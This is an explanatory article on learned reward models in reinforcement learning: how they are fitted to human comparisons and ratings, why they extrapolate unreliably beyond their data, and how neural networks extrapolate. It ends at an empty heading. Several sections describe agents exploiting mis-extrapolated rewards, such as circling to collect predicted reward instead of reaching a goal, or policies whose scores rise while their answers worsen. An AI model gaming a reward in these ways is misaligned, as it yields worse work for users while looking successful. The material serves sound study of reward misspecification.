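# Learned reward functions beyond their training data: how fitted rewards extrapolate and why optimisation finds false optima

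## What is a learned reward function, and what lies outside its data?

A learned reward function, or reward model, is usually a neural network trained on human judgements of some examples of behaviour so that it can score behaviour nobody has judged. Developers use reward models to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. The judgements cover a limited set of examples, but the system being trained may behave in ways that resemble those examples closely, loosely or hardly at all. A reward model's good fit to its data therefore does not guarantee that it will score other behaviour accurately.

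Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation and acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with one answer and one score.

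### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one down

Some tasks come with a reward, such as the score in an Atari game or the results of running code against tests, but most do not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer could write a rough formula in terms of a robot's sensors, but the robot would often satisfy the formula without doing what the designer wanted. Having a person score every action is impractical, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead collected a small number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them, and used the model to score the rest. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which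 nobody had a formula, from 900 judgements made in under an hour.

The approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer given without reasoning may be as hard as finding it. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use the checker as the reward instead of a learned model. But as Liu and colleagues point out, such checks cover only a narrow kind of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone.

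### Two ways of fitting a reward to judgements

The standard procedure for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

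The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer normally converts the network's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next word. The new layer instead converts it into a single number, typically by a weighted sum.

Suppose first that raters give each answer a number, say from 1 to 7. Fitting is then ordinary regression. Write r for the true reward, meaning the score that the people concerned would want an answer to receive, and r-hat for the reward model's estimate of it. The procedure adjusts the network's weights until the average of the squared error is as small as it can make it:

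squared error = (r-hat(answer) − rating)²

The other kind of data is the comparison, in which a rater sees answers A and B and picks the better one. To turn choices into scores, most projects use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r-hat(A) − r-hat(B))))

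The loss for one comparison, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If answer A scores 5 and answer B scores 3, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the rater does pick A, the loss is 0.13 and the fitting procedure moves the scores only slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 2.13 and the procedure pushes the scores together about seven times as hard as it would have pushed them apart. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. They also allow for careless raters by assuming that one choice in ten is random, which lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and keeps the predicted probability from exceeding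 0.95, however wide the gap in scores.

A single ranking supplies many comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Numerical ratings are also easy to convert into comparisons. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) used one set of human scores for both methods, first fitting the scores with squared error and then splitting the scored summaries into pairs.

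Whether comparisons or ratings work better seems to depend on the task. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than ratings. When they replaced the human with a program that reported the true reward exactly, comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. For language models, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found almost no difference. The best version of each scored 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and a model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons reached 93.7.

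### What a score means

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 3 predict the same choices as −3 and −5, or 1,005 and 1,003, so the data give no reason to prefer one of these pairs over another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) formally state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the score function only up to a constant shift. For language models, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to another scores 1, that is no evidence that the first answer is better.

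The zero point and sign of a learned reward have no meaning until someone chooses a reference point, and that choice is a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The InstructGPT developers did the same with their contractors' example answers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) rescaled their rewards every 100,000 steps to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose 0.05 by trial because training was very sensitive to it. In all three projects, a negative score means that the model rates an output below the reference average, not that the output is bad. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which of several answers to one prompt ranks highest,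 but it can matter a good deal in games and control tasks whose episodes can end early.

Raters can give the reward scale a meaningful zero if developers ask for one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject every answer on offer and fixed the score of rejection at zero. A positive score then means that a typical rater would rather accept the answer than reject it. The model is Bradley-Terry with rejection added as an option. Without that option, a system that picks the top-scoring answer may be picking the least bad of several poor answers.

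A reward function fitted to numerical ratings can give scores outside the rating scale, even though a 6 on a seven-point scale has a meaning before anything is fitted. If the function is a weighted sum, its output can be any number. Suppose answers of 100 words averaged a rating of 3 and answers of 200 words averaged 5. A straight line through those two points gives a 500-word answer a score of 11 out of 7. Minimising squared error keeps predictions close to the ratings on the rated examples, but nothing in ordinary regression keeps them close to the ratings that other examples would get.

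### Inside and outside the data

The training distribution is the range of behaviour the rated examples came from, together with how often each kind occurred. In the Reddit project, it consisted of posts from certain forums, each with a few summaries, some by the original poster and some by language models of the day. The developers had kept only posts whose human summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. The support of a distribution is the region where it has any examples. A summary of a legal contract lies outside the support of the Reddit data.

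The strict definition is less helpful for language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) observes that an ordinary language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. No answer to a rated prompt therefore lies outside the support of the model's distribution. But a text with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a hundred thousand, so it affects the fit no more than an impossible text would. The term "out of distribution" covers both inputs that are very rare among the rated examples and inputs that could not have occurred there.

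Interpolation is prediction between rated examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. With one variable, such as length, the difference is clear. If the rated answers run from 100 to 200 words, scoring a 150-word answer is interpolation and scoring a 500-word answer is extrapolation. But a language model's internal representation has thousands of coordinates (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and there "between" has no obvious meaning. An answer can have ordinary length, tone and vocabulary and still combine them in a way that no rated answer did. In practice, researchers call it extrapolation whenever the input differs from the data in a way that affects the score.

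Developers usually check a reward model by fitting it to some of the ratings and counting how often it correctly predicts the rest. This held-out test catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it gives no information about inputs outside the training distribution. Two reward models that agree on every input the distribution can produce and disagree wildly on everything else have the same training loss and the same held-out accuracy, and a larger test set from the same source would not separate them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a model that can represent the raters' preferences, Bradley-Terry fitting recovers the right probabilities for practically every pair of the kind compared in the data, but their theorem does not cover other pairs.

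They also fitted simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose instructions. The model fitted to UltraFeedback's own comparisons ordered 82.2% of the test pairs correctly. The other three scored between 74.0% and 78.4%, and the two lowest scores came from models fitted to datasets that concentrate on safety. Not all of that drop is due to coverage, since the datasets also differ in how clear-cut their comparisons are.

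Extrapolation does not always fail. The larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* was fitted only to Reddit summaries, yet it agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, close to the 66.9% on which raters agreed with one another. Nobody could have inferred this from the Reddit test set, so finding out required new judgements of news summaries.

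### How the policy changes what the model has to score

The simpler of two common ways to use a reward model to get better behaviour is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This changes which answers reach the user without changing the language model. When n is 1,000, the returned answer typically scores higher than 99.9% of what the model writes.

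Reinforcement learning alters the policy. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure raises the probability of the high scorers, over many rounds. Left alone, this can take the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance and maximise

average r-hat − lambda × KL divergence

where lambda is a number that sets how much distance costs. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For each answer the new policy writes, ask how many times likelier that answer has become, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers. The unit is the nat. A policy that has not moved scores zero. One that now writes only what used to be its top-scoring thousandth of answers, in the same proportions as before, has moved by the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.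 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the penalty: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

When a reward model is used to train a policy, its scores change the policy, and the changed policy writes the answers that the model must score next. In most uses of machine learning, the predictions don't affect the inputs; a weather forecast, for example, does not change the weather. In the InstructGPT project, most of the comparisons used answers from models trained by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the answers people compared and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. If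 the gap grows large enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Collecting more comparisons of the original kind need not make the learned reward accurate on a later policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues consider the case of unlimited comparisons between the starting policy's answers. Fitting then finds the network weights that best approximate human judgement on those answers. Different weights would generally be best for a later policy's answers, and the two sets of weights usually coincide only at the first step of training, before the policy has changed. This argument assumes that no weights reproduce human judgement exactly. If some did, fitting to unlimited data from a policy that gives every text a nonzero probability would eventually find them. Real projects have an imperfect network and tens of thousands of comparisons,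 and from its first update the policy starts to move away from the answers those comparisons cover.

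## Why can a curve that fits every rating be wrong beyond them?

Suppose raters score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10 and care only about length. Let x be the length in hundreds of words. Answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words get ratings of 3, 6, 8 and 9, and nobody has rated anything longer. A developer fits a curve to these four ratings and uses it to score answers of up to 1,000 words.

The straight line with the smallest total squared error is

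r-hat(x) = 1.5 + 2x

The curve misses each rating by half a point, which looks like a good fit on an eleven-point scale. At x = 10 it gives 21.5, more than twice the highest possible rating.

The actual ratings rise by less each time (3 points, then 2, then 1), so a curve that bends should do better. The quadratic

r-hat(x) = −0.5x² + 4.5x − 1

passes exactly through all four points. It also gives −1 to an answer with no words and −6 to an answer of 1,000 words, although the scale has no negative ratings.

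Many other curves also fit the ratings exactly. The product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) is zero at every rated length, so the developer can multiply it by any number c, add it to the quadratic, and still match all four ratings. At x = 10, or 1,000 words, the product is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024, so the score is 24.24 with c = +0.01 and −36.24 with c = −0.01. Between 100 and 400 words, these two curves never differ by more than 0.02, which is too little to see on a graph.

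The developer could also connect the points and predict the last rating, 9, for every longer answer. Or the developer could use a Gaussian process, a method that assumes similar inputs have similar values and whose predictions return to a preset average where there are no data nearby. If that average is 6.5, the mean of the four ratings, and similarity fades over about a hundred words, the prediction is within 0.05 of 6.5 by 700 words.

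Now suppose that readers lose patience with long answers, and that the true rating at 1,000 words would be 2.

| Curve | Largest miss on the four ratings | Score at 1,000 words | Highest score between 0 and 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 21.5 | 21.5, at 1,000 words |
| Quadratic | 0 | −6 | 9.1, at 450 words |
| Quadratic with c = +0.01 | 0 | 24.24 | 24.24, at 1,000 words |
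| Quadratic with c = −0.01 | 0 | −36.24 | 9.1, at about 434 words |
| Flat after 400 words | 0 | 9 | 9, anywhere from 400 to 1,000 words |
| Gaussian process | 0 | 6.5 | 9.0, at about 415 words |

A system that chose the highest-scoring length would write 1,000 words if it used the line or the curve with c = +0.01. That answer's true rating would be 2, lower than any rating in the data. With the plain quadratic, the curve with c = −0.01 or the Gaussian process, it would write between 415 and 450 words, just past the longest rated answer, where a true rating near 9 is plausible. The flat curve gives a tie, so the system might write 400 words or 1,000.

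All six curves are wrong at 1,000 words, but the size of the error doesn't predict the harm. The curve with c = −0.01 has the largest error, 38 points, yet it leads to a sensible length, while the line is off by 19.5 points and leads to the worst length. If readers had loved 1,000-word answers, the low scores would have caused the harm, because the system would never have written such an answer.

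### The assumed form decides

Five curves match the ratings equally well, so the prediction at 1,000 words depends on the form that the developer assumed. Preferring the simplest curve that fits is reasonable up to a point. It rules out adding a term in c without a reason, and there is some evidence for the quadratic. If the developer hides the 400-word rating and fits each curve to the other three, the quadratic predicts exactly 9 and the line predicts 10.7.

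But this test checks the quadratic only one step past the data, and 1,000 words is six steps past. It also isn't obvious which curve is simplest. The line has fewer terms than the quadratic, and its half-point errors could be noise. A curve that stays flat after the last rating is simple in a different way. To choose between them, the developer needs a belief about how readers respond to long answers, and these four ratings can't provide it.

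The same is true of models other than polynomials. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) reports that, in both experiments and theory, extrapolation depends strongly on a model's structure, and gives protein engineering as an example. It also reports that when data have many variables, most new inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region that contains every data point and every straight line between two points in the region. An input outside this region, such as a 1,000-word answer, looks unusual when length is the only variable, but is normal when there are thousands of variables.

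Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of texts a language model could produce multiplies with every added token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, but a typical reward model learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Some built-in tendency of the neural network must determine how it scores the other texts, as the choice of a line or a quadratic did here, although nobody writes that tendency down as a formula.

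### Why more ratings of the same kind may not help

The developer might collect more ratings of answers between 100 and 400 words long to find out whether c is +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose individual ratings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of one point. The two curves are furthest apart at about 138 and 362 words, where the gap is 0.02. Even if every new rating were at one of those lengths, the developer would need about 10,000 to reduce the standard error to half the gap. A single rating at 1,000 words would show which curve is right, because the curves are 60 points apart there.

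Ten thousand ratings are enough to tell the two curves apart only because both are polynomials, and a polynomial's shape over any interval determines its shape everywhere. If the developer also allows curves that follow the quadratic up to 400 words and then turn in any direction, no number of ratings of texts under 400 words could tell them apart.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove general results of this kind about what a learning algorithm could recover from unlimited data in tasks with many steps. If raters compare whole episodes and make errors as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the comparisons determine the reward on every step that some episode can reach, apart from a reshuffling of reward between steps that doesn't change the best policy. The reward on unreachable steps can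 be anything. This does no harm if the agent trains in the same environment, since it can't reach those steps either. But if developers use the reward in an environment where very different situations are reachable, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions over others.

The reassuring half of this result holds only if the data cover every possible episode. A chatbot can write a 1,000-word answer, so such an answer is reachable in the theorem's sense. But if the data include no such answers, the reward for them is as unconstrained as the reward for an unreachable step.

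When a reward is learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons, a small change in the environment can be enough to make it wrong. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. If both outcomes are worth 1, the action is worth 1 on average. If A is worth 11 and B is worth −9, the average is also 1, so an expert would behave the same way. In an environment where A happens 90% of the time, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but is worth 9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action, a reward that fits the demonstrations can give an action any average value once the probabilities of its outcomes change.

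Experiments with language models have found the same kind of ambiguity. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data and found that they diverged on other data. They disagreed more when they started from different pretraining runs (the initial training on general text). This fits the polynomial example, because where the human preferences did not determine the scores, something else about the model did. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same small language model on about 50,000 comparisons and found that their scores differed substantially. Adding a constant to each model's scores would not have removed the differences, so the arbitrary zero point of scores learned from comparisons can't explain them.

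The kind of comparison matters as well as the number. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. A reward model trained on it can learn to prefer good formatting, or refusals in the right places, without learning anything about subtle falsehoods. Adding another hundred thousand comparisons of the same kind would not fix this.

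Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class this failure as "fundamental", meaning that fully overcoming it would take a different method. They stress that it can happen even when every label is correct. Calling it fundamental seems too pessimistic for any particular gap, since one rating at 1,000 words would have shown that the straight line was wrong, but it is more convincing for all gaps together, because no affordable set of ratings covers everything a capable policy could do.

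### When a falsely negative score changes behaviour

The quadratic predicts −6 at 1,000 words, which is impossible as a rating, and clipping the scores to the scale would remove it. If the chatbot has to write something and is free to choose the length, the minus sign doesn't affect which length it picks, but it matters when one of the options always scores zero. Suppose a user asks for exactly 1,000 words and the chatbot can decline for a score of 0. Under the quadratic it declines, because 0 is higher than −6, although it would have answered under the true rating of 2.

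In games and robotics, the option worth zero is usually to end the episode. The agent adds up its reward over many steps and gets nothing more after the end. If 20 steps remain and the reward model gives each ordinary step −0.1, continuing is worth −2 in total and stopping is worth 0, so the agent does best to stop. If the reward is 0.2 higher, at +0.1 per step, continuing is worth +2 and the agent does best to continue.

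*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. If the reward becomes +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal this change if raters choose by the total reward in each clip. Christiano and colleagues set the average predicted reward to zero because its position is "underdetermined by our learning problem". Whether an ordinary step counts as a gain or a loss is then a by-product of that convention. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length, which removes the option of stopping early.

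They also question whether people judge clips by total reward. They propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. A car speeding towards a wall has not yet lost any points, but most people would prefer a clip of a car that swerves away with a scrape. Shifting the reward can change which decisions are best, so if people judge by regret, their comparisons contain information about the zero point. In a delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. The proof that comparisons based on regret are sufficient assumes that every possible pair of clips appears infinitely often, so the idea doesn't help with missing data. It also offers little for chatbots, because regret and total reward predict the same choices when both clips start in the same place and run to the end, as two answers to the same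 prompt do.

Some methods fix the sign of the reward before they see any data. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "expert", one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of the first in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before following the same route to the goal. Each move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, the move back about zero, and the move to the goal about 0.48. If each step's reward counts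 for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns about 0.77 in total and the detour about 1.06.

They also ran a test without a learned reward. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive amount, and trained a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it gets into a bad pose. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score because it learned to stay upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. To correct this, they also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero.

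Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two errors survival bias and termination bias. They argue that the remedy fails when an episode can end in several ways. In one of their tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red door counts as success, and an agent that has learned to value ending the episode may open the wrong one. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. It did better in their small grid worlds, but their argument for it relies on a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert, and that agents tend to cut episodes short.

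Software details alone can change the direction of the error. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested three implementations of one imitation algorithm on two tiny tasks that differ only in whether the reward for each step is +1 or −1. Two implementations prolonged episodes in both tasks, and the third ended them early.

Those rewards came from demonstrations, but rewards fitted to human ratings have the same problem. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied 46 people who had trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. All but one gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose agents played Tetris very badly. Nineteen of the 46 had trained agents on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the episode ends at the top. The researchers took reward models fitted to these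 19 people's ratings and had agents maximise the predicted reward. When the agent valued future reward as much as immediate reward, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. The agents the researchers watched went round in circles, collecting predicted reward and never reaching the goal. For every model, the predicted reward per episode was higher when the agent valued future reward this much than when it considered only the next step.

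More accurate reward models would probably not have helped here, because the positive bias was in the ratings. The trainers had also given those ratings to agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have rated a circling agent differently. In simpler tasks, letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, because reaching the goal no longer cut off the reward.

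A falsely low score can also go uncorrected. Freire and colleagues consider an agent that learns its reward from comparisons of its own behaviour and happens to reach an excellent situation that nobody has rated. The predicted reward there is more or less random, so it is likely to be lower than the reward for some decent situation already in the data. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent situation, which stops appearing in the clips that raters see, so their ratings can't correct the low score.

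## How do neural networks extrapolate a reward?

A neural network could in principle predict anything where it has no data, but training makes some predictions much more common than others. Researchers have found two patterns that seem to contradict each other. As the input moves away from the data, the prediction either keeps rising or falling in a straight line or drifts back towards an average. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers, so applying it to reward models takes some inference. A few experiments have tested language reward models directly, and their results fit neither pattern neatly.

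### Predictions that continue in a straight line

A simple neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The graph of a ReLU has one bend, so the graph of a network of ReLUs consists of straight pieces that meet at bends. The number of bends is finite, so the prediction changes at a constant rate far enough out in any direction.

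This argument doesn't show how far out the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly a two-layer ReLU network approaches its final slope. Their theorem covers the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts by adding up the new input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a fitted weight. Let f be the network's prediction and v a direction from the origin. At distance t in that direction, the slope over a further step h is

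slope = (f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h

As the distance t along a direction grows, the slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and this constant is O(1/t), so going ten times as far cuts the upper bound on the difference to about a tenth.

In experiments with ordinary, finite networks, predictions began to follow straight lines almost at the edge of the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks to fit simple functions such as quadratics and cosines, in more than 2,000 combinations of task and settings. For each network, they recorded 100 predictions along each of 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the data out to about ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to each set. R-squared, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases.

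*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU network trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, the network's output continues at roughly the curve's slope at that point, which is 6. It therefore predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. With the four length ratings, the prediction would be too high instead of too low. If the last linear piece passed through the final two ratings, it would predict 15 out of 10 at 1,000 words.

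Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network learns to extrapolate a linear function correctly only if its training examples come from a region that includes points in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. With enough such data, the network converges to the target everywhere. When they fixed one of the inputs at 0.1, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the errors outside the data were much larger. Ordinary linear regression needs data in fewer directions because it uses the same slope on both sides of zero, while a ReLU network can bend there and continue at a different slope.

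They connect this to misleading correlations. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, the network may extrapolate wrongly to camels elsewhere. A set of ratings would have the same problem if every polite answer in it were also accurate. Human preferences are unlikely to meet either condition, because people don't value each extra paragraph as much as the last, and raters see only some combinations of qualities.

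Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU. One of these, GELU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, which gives a curve close to ReLU without the corner. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and close to a sloping line on the other, but a network of these units can slope on both sides. Rocha and colleagues fitted 64 GELU units to the same quadratic and measured final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The input had a positive weight in 34 of the units and a negative weight in the other 30, so some units contributed a slope on each side. The network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

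They repeated this with networks of different sizes, and the predictions of 14 out of 15 diverged on both sides. The exception fitted its data badly, and all its input weights were positive. With sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Linear extrapolation also makes classifiers overconfident far from their training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier assign some class a probability close to 1. As the input is scaled up, each score eventually changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and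 the others keeps growing. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region where the network is linear.

With two classes, the conversion from scores to probabilities is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the numbers describing answer A kept growing, a ReLU reward model would therefore become almost certain that A was better than answer B, or that it was worse, regardless of what raters would have thought of A.

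### Predictions that return to an average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant. This constant was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that best fits the training labels if the network ignores its input. For squared error it is the average label, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

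The study used seven image datasets, with subjects including everyday objects, animals, skin lesions and faces, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. It tested the networks on noisy or blurred pictures, sketches and other artistic styles, patients from other countries, and reviews by other users. It used three loss functions: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a number together with its uncertainty. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the study trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions were to the optimal constant. This trend was fairly consistent across datasets and losses.

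Of these datasets, the reviews are the most similar to what a language reward model scores, but they are weaker evidence than the images. The researchers kept only misclassified test reviews, to make them differ more from the training reviews. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection might explain some of the drift.

In their explanation, the weights in each layer of a trained network respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the internal representations of training examples lie mostly along those directions. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside them, so multiplying it by the weights gives smaller numbers. This repeats in later layers until little of the input is left and the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output. When the researchers calculated what a network would output if the representation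 at a late layer were zero, so that only the biases contributed, the result was close to the optimal constant.

They also report two exceptions. In the first, they altered images of handwritten digits by small amounts in the directions that most increased a classifier's error. These adversarial images were easy to tell apart from the originals, but the predictions for them were further from the constant than those for ordinary digits, and the internal features were larger. In the second, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added more speckled noise. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce an extreme prediction if it contains a lot of something the network responds to.

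In the reward-prediction task, a network looked at an image and predicted the reward for each of eleven options. Naming the right class out of ten earned +1, naming a wrong class cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. An agent then took the option with the highest predicted reward. A guess made without seeing the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

As the images became noisier, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained and earned less reward as the images became less familiar.

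The agent became cautious because of the rewards it was given. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than one ninth of a point, the average reward for guessing would be above zero, and the same drift would make the agent guess.

### Two meanings of "further away"

Both findings can be true of the same network because they concern different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues study inputs that move away from the origin without limit. Kang and colleagues change the content of an image, for example by adding noise or replacing a photograph with a sketch, while keeping pixel values within their usual range. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness is bounded.

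Scaling up an input makes a network's features grow, while replacing familiar content with unfamiliar content usually makes them shrink. For example, if every input number becomes ten times as large, so does the weighted sum inside a single unit. If the input instead stays the same size but points in a random direction, its typical overlap with the unit's weights is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the weighted sum is then typically about 1/64 of its largest possible value.

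Rocha and colleagues attribute the drift towards a constant to three causes: bounded outputs, such as probabilities; normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network; and inputs with many dimensions. The first two can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also found the drift with squared error, which doesn't bound the output, and saw features shrink in networks without normalisation. The number of dimensions and the kind of change seem to matter more.

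Layer normalisation affects how a network's predictions change as inputs grow. It rescales the numbers in a layer to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. Transformers, the networks behind language models, apply it or something similar many times. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied its effect in the same idealised regime that Xu and colleagues used. They prove that one such layer keeps the expected prediction within a finite limit for every possible input. Without it, some training datasets lead to predictions of unlimited size. In their small experiments, the predictions of networks with layer normalisation levelled off soon after the data ended.

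This probably rules out an infinite reward from a transformer, but the reward could still be much too high. The limit in the theorem depends on the number of training examples and may be far above any score in the data. In the LLaMA models, for example, a normalisation step comes just before the last layer, so the score is a weighted sum of numbers whose overall size is roughly fixed. With 4,096 of those numbers, a representation perfectly aligned with the weights would score about 64 times as high as a typical one pointing in a random direction.

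Text can't be multiplied by ten, since it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but it can contain more of something, such as words, headings or compliments. The theorems don't establish whether a language reward model's score would keep rising in a straight line as an answer gained more of these.

### What each pattern would do to a reward

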